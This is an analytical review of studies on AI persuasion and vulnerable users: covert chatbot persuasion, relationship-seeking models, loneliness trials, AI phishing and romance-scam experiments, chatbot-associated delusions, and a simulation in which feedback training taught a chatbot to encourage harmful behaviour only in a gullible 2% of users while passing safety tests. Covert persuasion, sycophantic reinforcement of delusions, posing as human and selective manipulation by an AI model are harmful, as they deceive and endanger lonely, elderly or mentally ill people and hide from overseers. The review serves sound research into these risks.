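*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated contact in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

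Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

People in the third group had used a chatbot for eight weeks before their open conversation. The conversation had an effect of roughly 9 points, close to the 9.4 that Hackenburg and colleagues found with chatbots participants had not used before. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues and samples, but it doesn't suggest that weeks of ordinary use make the average person much easier to persuade.

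Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for economic policy, which few people discuss with a chatbot every day, but weaker for subjects that users bring up themselves. A lonely person might talk about her health, savings or family every evening, so a chatbot with a hidden aim on one of those subjects would have far more chances to pursue it.

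### How large the effect on heavy or lonely users could be

The average covert effect depends on how often the topic came up and how much people's views changed when it did. If it came up for only one participant in ten, and the others' views didn't change, the average effect in that tenth would be 0.34 standard deviations, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. A small average could therefore mean that covert persuasion is weak or that the topic rarely came up.

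The same calculation applies to any group that might account for the whole effect, such as the heaviest or loneliest users. The right-hand column below assumes three equal-sized groups and a pretest that explains 75% of the variance in final answers.

| Who moved | Their average effect | Smallest detectable gap between them and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally | 0.9 points | Not applicable |
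| Only the loneliest 20% | 4.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Only the loneliest 10% | 8.5 points | 5.1 points |
| Only the loneliest 5% | 17 points | 7.0 points |

An experiment of this size would probably detect a lonely minority that accounted for the entire effect, if the researchers had measured loneliness beforehand. It would probably miss a smaller difference. For example, if the loneliest tenth moved three times as far as everyone else, they would move 2.1 points on average and everyone else 0.7, and the 1.4-point gap would be far too small to detect.

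The average also limits how many people could have changed their views dramatically. If nobody moved away from the chatbot's position, at most 1.4% of participants could have moved toward it by 60 points or more. The limit could be higher because of sampling error. Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the average would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points, and with an average of 1.9 the limit would be about 3%.

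Comparing heavy and light users is also difficult because how much people use a chatbot during an experiment can depend on what it says to them. People who find the covert arguments irritating may stop using it, which leaves the more receptive people among the heavy users. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people according to how much they used chatbots before the experiment.

### AI that tries to form relationships

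If attachment makes people easier to persuade, researchers need to know whether a chatbot's design can produce it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with a version of the language model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

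The researchers controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions, claim personal experiences and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Unlike written instructions, the strongest settings kept working even when simulated users asked the model to behave differently.

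Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths. They also randomly chose whether the person would discuss emotional topics or British policy, and whether the model would remember earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Type of outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | Attachment | +10.3 points |
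| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | Attachment | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | Attachment | +5.8 points |
| Relying on the AI or acting on its advice | Attachment | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | Attachment | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health | Wellbeing | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, including loneliness | Wellbeing | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |
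| Belief that AI is actually conscious | Belief | +4.9 points |

The attachment and wellbeing results are not evidence of persuasion. The reliance score comes closest, because it includes a question about whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. But people can act on good advice without being unusually easy to persuade.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is more relevant. The relationship-seeking model simulated feelings, and after a month its users were more inclined to think that AI systems in general have feelings. Among 1,506 other people who had only one session, the same difference was 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the belief needs repeated contact to develop. However, they surveyed the single-session group after about a month without the AI, so the effect of one session may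 have faded.

Attachment also changed over the month, which a single session could not have shown. People rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, particularly in the final week. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had only one session.

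#### How many people became dependent

Kirk and colleagues also looked for differences between people by calculating whether each participant's liking for the AI, and their sadness when conversations ended, rose or fell over the month. They found that liking fell but sadness rose in 23% of participants, a pattern they call a signal of "dependency formation".

The classification used only the direction of each change, so even a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness were enough to count. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the result doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of users became dependent.

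The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern (about 4 in 100). The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI and people who discussed policy with a cold one. These are net differences, so the AI could have moved more people than this into the pattern while moving others out of it.

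The sample included few of the people of most concern. About 4% of participants, or roughly 80 people spread over five versions of the model, had used AI daily for companionship or emotional support before the trial. The trial also excluded people who failed an initial attention or engagement check, as in other Prolific studies.

#### Why a friendly chatbot might persuade people less often

Attachment could make people trust a chatbot's arguments more, but a friendlier chatbot may argue less. The steered model scored 37% at its coldest setting and 89% at its friendliest on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These settings were slightly more extreme than those in the trial.

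A chatbot might therefore agree with an isolated person's false belief. Persuasion experiments usually measure how far a chatbot moves people towards a position it was told to defend, so they aren't designed to detect the effect of this agreement. Someone who would have abandoned the belief after talking to a friend, but keeps it after talking to a chatbot, would show no change on the attitude scale. Researchers could find the effect only by comparing that person with similar people who had talked to someone else, or to a chatbot that disagreed.

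### Does heavy use make people lonely?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned people to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, none of which measures persuasion.

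People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, after accounting for their initial scores. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topics, not how long people talked, so the result has at least two possible explanations.

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. The adjustment for initial loneliness accounts for part of this, but not for changes during the month. For example, a breakup in the second week could make a man lonelier and also lead him to start talking to ChatGPT every night.

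The adjustment is also incomplete because questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. Suppose 80% of the variation in scores reflects real loneliness and the rest is error, lonelier people use chatbots more (a correlation of 0.3), and nobody's loneliness changes. The same kind of analysis would still find that people whose use was one standard deviation higher finished about 0.06 standard deviations lonelier than expected. This is because some lonely people score too low on the first questionnaire, and their heavier use then helps to predict their later scores.

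The other reading is that time with a chatbot replaces time with people and makes users lonelier. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no group that went without a chatbot.

If lonely people use chatbots more, a chatbot with a hidden aim would have more opportunities to influence them, even if each conversation affected them no more than anyone else. If chatbot use makes people lonelier, the number of people with no one to check a chatbot's claims with would grow over time. Both could be true, with loneliness and heavy use reinforcing each other.

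#### What random assignment adds

Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, but the differences were very small, with coefficients for loneliness of 0.04 or less. Random assignment doesn't fully protect even these comparisons from bias, because the analysis adjusted for daily use. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so use was partly a result of the assignment. Adjusting for it can introduce differences between groups that started out alike.

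People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the month, and people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent on the chatbot. These results were exploratory, and the study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the same people would have become lonelier anyway. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but they rated their trust only at the end of the month.

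A cleaner design randomly assigns people to use a chatbot or do something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did this over three weeks with Replika, an AI companion app. It set out to test whether lonelier people would come to see the chatbot as more human, and whether they were more susceptible to its effects on their social lives. Both questions are about moderators of social effects rather than of persuasion.

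*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. If initial scores explained 75% of the variance in final ones, a trial of this size could reliably detect a gap of about 0.44 standard deviations between the loneliest third and everyone else.

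These trials provide little evidence about very heavy use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Evidence about people who talk with a chatbot for hours every day has to come from other sources, including clinical cases.

### Testing whether lonely or attached people are easier to persuade

Few studies appear to have directly tested whether loneliness, companion-app use or attachment affects how much AI persuades people. The conspiracy experiments had only an indirect measure of isolation. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues measured five broad personality traits, including extraversion, and none of them predicted how much confidence people lost in the experts. An extravert can still be lonely, so this result is also weak evidence about loneliness.

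Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's warmth, which might be expected to produce some attachment. Warmth did not consistently make the chatbot more persuasive. Most people lost confidence in the experts both when the chatbot was warm and personalised its arguments and when it was neither warm nor personalised. But each person had only one conversation, which leaves little time for attachment to grow.

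The trial by Kirk and colleagues collected much of the data needed for a direct test. The researchers measured loneliness and social contact at the start. Every week, they had participants discuss moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, in tasks designed to measure influence. They left the results for a separate paper. The relationship-seeking and cold groups together had about 1,600 people. If answers vary as much as in the earlier examples, that is enough for a single task to detect a difference of roughly 4 points between the loneliest fifth and everyone else in how much the AI's friendliness added to persuasion. Combining several weeks would improve the precision.

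*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset that follows people through persuasive conversations with AI over time, could help to show how effects build up. Testing the whole supposed route, from loneliness through attachment to persuasion, would take a new experiment with several features:

- **Recruitment:** Researchers would recruit equal numbers of lonely and less lonely people, and measure loneliness, social contact and existing chatbot use before anyone was assigned to a group.
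- **Attachment:** They would randomly give people a relationship-seeking or a plain chatbot for at least four weeks. Comparing people who happened to become attached with people who didn't would mix the effect of attachment with whatever caused it.
- **Persuasion:** Each chatbot would argue for a position with some people and stay neutral on the issue with others. The position should be harmless, such as which of two charities deserves a donation.
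- **Other people:** Some participants, chosen at random, would discuss the issue with another person before the final survey. If isolation matters because nobody argues back, this discussion should reduce the effect most among isolated people.
- **Follow-up:** A second survey a month later would show whether isolated people keep more of the change.

A study needs far fewer participants if it deliberately recruits lonely people. If answers vary by 12.5 points around what the pretest predicts, detecting a 3-point gap in persuasion between lonely and less lonely people takes about 2,200 participants when half are lonely, and about 6,000 when only a tenth are. Testing whether a relationship-seeking chatbot widens that gap by 3 points would take about 8,700 participants, even if half were lonely.

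## Evidence about at-risk people from scams, clinical cases and chatbot records

Ethics committees keep many at-risk people out of persuasion experiments, but scammers and ordinary chatbots can still reach them. Evidence about these people comes from simulated scams, medical records and chatbot companies' logs. This evidence measures outcomes closer to serious harm than attitude scales do, but little of it includes a control group.

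### Phishing emails to older volunteers

Phishing means sending a genuine-looking message to get someone to open a link or hand over information. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. The volunteers, whom a Reuters journalist helped recruit, belonged to a large seniors' community or a seniors' computer club and had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each received one to three messages, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event.

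Twelve people, or 11%, opened a link. With so few volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.5% to 18%.

The study can't show whether older people are easier to deceive, because Heiding and Lermen sent no emails to younger people. If younger people were deceived half as often, a study would need about 390 people in each age group to reliably detect the difference. The study also had no comparison with emails written by humans, so it can't show how much the AI contributed.

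Someone who opens a fraudulent link may still refuse to pay. But Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers may have been unusually careful because they knew they were in a study about emails. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Older people can also lose more when a fraud succeeds. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 per victim, according to FBI figures cited in the paper. Losses that large would be a reason to protect older people even if they were no easier to deceive than anyone else.

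### A simulated romance scam

In a romance-investment scam, the scammer spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text message, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment that simulated the friendship stage. Prada reported on it in August 2026 in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*.

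The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scam tactics. The other was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to pass as human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

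*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports a study that 32 people enrolled in and 22 finished. Ten of the 22 (46%) agreed to the AI's request and four (18%) to the human's. They gave the AI an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5 and the human 3.31.

The evidence on trust is fairly strong for such a small study (P = 0.007), but the evidence on the apps is weaker. Each person received both app requests, so the strength of that evidence depends on how their answers overlapped. If all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If only three of them did, it would be 7%. The AI's request may also have been harder to refuse, because it asked for help trying out an app it claimed to have written, while the human suggested a puzzle game.

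Gressel and colleagues compared an AI with a human but had no group without a conversation, so we can't tell how many people would have installed the app anyway. They also didn't compare age groups, although participants ranged from 18 to over 65. With 11 older and 11 younger people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 60 percentage points or more in rates of agreement.

Most participants came from a university community, and the researchers screened out people in severe distress. The researchers suggest that people with less digital experience may be at greater risk, which is plausible, but the experiment can't test it.

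#### How scammers look for the tail

Scammers select their targets rather than working with a random sample. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. They found that scammers screen people early for money and for signs of susceptibility, such as loneliness, eagerness for connection and a lack of scepticism. Scammers drop people who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

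Suppose one person in 1,000 is susceptible, and scammers contact 100,000 people. If their screening keeps 90% of the susceptible people and 1% of everyone else, they are left with 90 susceptible people and 999 others. The susceptible share has risen from 0.1% to about 8%.

The average effect in the general population is a poor guide to the danger, because scammers spend most of their effort on people who have passed their screening. Screening is expensive when people do it, but an AI that could hold the early conversations cheaply would let scammers search a much larger population for the same rare targets.

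### Delusions during long conversations with chatbots

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases in which psychosis begins or worsens while someone is using a chatbot heavily. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, explains that it is not an established diagnosis.

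*You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who first developed delusions during a period of immersive chatbot use. She recovered with treatment but became psychotic again three months later, while still using the chatbot heavily. It is unclear whether the chatbot contributed to the relapse, because she had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, either of which could explain it.

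*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes another case, a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin diagnosed a manic episode brought on by drugs. The chatbot could have worsened or prolonged the episode without starting it.

Chat logs can show how a belief developed from message to message, in more detail than a patient is likely to remember. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses logs from 19 people who felt that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The participants came forward through a survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. People whose conversations caused no harm had no reason to volunteer.

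#### How constant agreement could strengthen a false belief

The usual explanation for these cases is the chatbot's sycophancy. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that sycophancy interacts with a person's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use. The user suggests an unlikely idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a more ambitious version.

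*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they receive could spiral into delusion. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are watching him. Each day, the chatbot mentions something that he thinks is twice as likely to be true if they are watching him as if they are not. After five days he would put the chance at 78%, and after ten days at 99%.

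He mistakenly treats the chatbot as an impartial source. If he knew it would support his suspicion whether or not it was true, he would stay at 10%. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts might not solve the problem, because it could still present only the true facts that fit his theory.

In this account, the people who change most may be those who happened to bring a false idea to an agreeable chatbot and kept talking about it. They need not share a personality trait or an illness. A short experiment with a chatbot that argues for an assigned position would include neither the agreement nor the prolonged conversation.

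*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. No people took part in the new conversations, so the test measures the chatbots' behaviour and not its effect on users.

#### Why a list of cases cannot give a rate or prove cause

The Human Line Project had collected almost 300 cases by early 2026. To turn that number into a rate, researchers would need to know how many people used chatbots in a similar way and how many cases went unreported. Even a count of cases can be hard to interpret. Two of the numbered "cases" in the case table of *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* are an expert letter and a literature review, neither of which describes an individual patient.

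To show that chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would also need to know how often it would have occurred without them. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, and 800 million adults use a chatbot. About 160,000 users would then have a first episode each year even if chatbots had no effect, so a few hundred cases could be coincidences. Chatbots could also cause several thousand extra episodes a year without producing an obvious rise in the total.

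The order of events is often unclear too. Someone who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night, so the heavy use could be an early symptom. Psychiatrists quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* call this a "chicken and egg" problem, so they use the term "AI-associated" psychosis.

#### What hospital records add

Hospital records provide a denominator for estimating how common AI-related delusions are, though not an ideal one. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients after noticing a rise in delusions involving AI. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that cases were rare overall but most common among people having their first episode of psychosis. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan,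 2026) reports that these patients accounted for 61% of the cases.

This suggests that first-episode patients are worth studying more closely, but they tend to be younger than other patients and may use chatbots more. Doctors may also ask them more questions about what changed before they became ill. The records can't be used to estimate the risk of using a chatbot, because they give rates among patients rather than among chatbot users.

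In Denmark, psychiatrists searched the notes of 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found these words in the notes of 126. For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, including 11 cases involving delusions. For 32, the notes described uses that seemed constructive, such as companionship or learning about an illness.

Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so these figures depend on what people happened to mention. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard still argues, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that the evidence is strong enough to advise caution for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That advice is reasonable even without proof that chatbots cause harm, because the harm to these patients could be serious if they do.

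### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

Chatbot companies can see conversations with people who never go to a hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

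*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. At that scale, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. An experiment with 2,000 participants would include only one or two such people, even if they were as likely to take part as anyone else.

These are people who may be at risk, whether or not ChatGPT has persuaded them of anything. Someone who arrived with a delusion counts the same as someone who developed one during the conversation, or someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor. But a user who calmly accepts bad investment advice isn't counted, because nothing in the conversation suggests a crisis.

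False alarms also matter when the signs are this rare, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If a detection system finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it will flag 0.07% of users. About 43% of those flags, or roughly 240,000 of the 560,000, will be false alarms.

A weekly figure doesn't give a yearly total either. The total for the year could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

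### Conversations that may distort beliefs or choices

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of influence as well as distress. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. One category, "reality distortion potential", was for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs. They also looked for conversations in which users left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude.

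Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes cases in which Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The number of people involved could be much smaller, because one person may have many of them.

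A separate measure comes closer to counting people who were persuaded. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

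The 0.048 figure includes adopted beliefs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing it by 0.076 does not show that about 63% of the severe conversations changed someone's beliefs. The study also had no control group, so some users might have reached the same belief without Claude. But the method misses anyone who acts on a false belief and never mentions it, which is why Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

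#### Vulnerability, attachment and deference to Claude

In the same records, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common when users were more vulnerable. The link was strongest for users who treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it.

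This fits the idea that trust and attachment make people easier to influence, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments on trust in AI. Claude rated both the user's attachment and the signs of distortion from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on both. People may also become attached to a chatbot because it has already convinced them of something. The researchers could not link conversations from the same user, so they could not see whether attachment or distortion came first over weeks or months.

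When users rated conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they approved of those with moderate or severe distortion potential more often than average. They also gave above-average ratings when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but low ratings when they had taken an action they regretted. A company that trained its model to earn more approval could therefore reward it for reinforcing beliefs that users didn't know were false.

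### How training on feedback could find a small vulnerable group

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training a chatbot on user feedback might do. Language models played the users and gave the chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one set of conversations, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. Most of the simulated users preferred sensible advice, but 2% were "gameable", meaning they approved when the chatbot encouraged the behaviour.

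The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the gameable users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The example below uses invented approval rates to show why.

| How the chatbot behaves | Approval from the ordinary 98% | Approval from the gameable 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful behaviour | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
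| Encourages only gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

If the chatbot encouraged everyone, its ratings would fall sharply, so training would quickly discourage this. But if the conversation contains any clue about which users are gameable, the chatbot gets the highest approval by treating them differently. This can happen without anyone deciding to target those users or knowing in advance which trait they share.

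An experiment that measures the average effect could easily miss a 30-point shift among gameable users. If they are 2% of users and nobody else moves, the average changes by only 0.6 points. Training could still produce that shift, because it adjusts the chatbot's replies to different kinds of conversation, and a million conversations would include 20,000 with gameable users.

Standard safety tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

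#### How far the simulation applies to real users

The simulation shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify a small group and treat it differently. It doesn't show that 2% of real people are gameable, since Williams and colleagues chose that number. It also doesn't show that anyone would change their behaviour, because in the therapy conversations the simulated users only rated a single reply.

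The task may also have been easier than in practice. The researchers described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and those users rewarded harmful replies fairly consistently. Real people give fewer clues, rate few of their conversations and may change their minds about what they like. But the selective behaviour also appeared when the descriptions did not call the users gullible, and it showed little sign of disappearing when fewer than 2% of users were gameable.

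Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as some real users reward harmful replies. The thumbs-up data from Claude make that assumption more plausible, but they don't show that the same users would reward such replies repeatedly.

Another result from Sharma and colleagues suggests that the incentive may be weaker in real training. They tested a preference model, which companies use to score possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference to the AI. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that encouraged such deference. This is somewhat reassuring about that preference model, but the test did not involve training a chatbot on individual users' feedback, which is how the simulated chatbot learned to single out the 2%.
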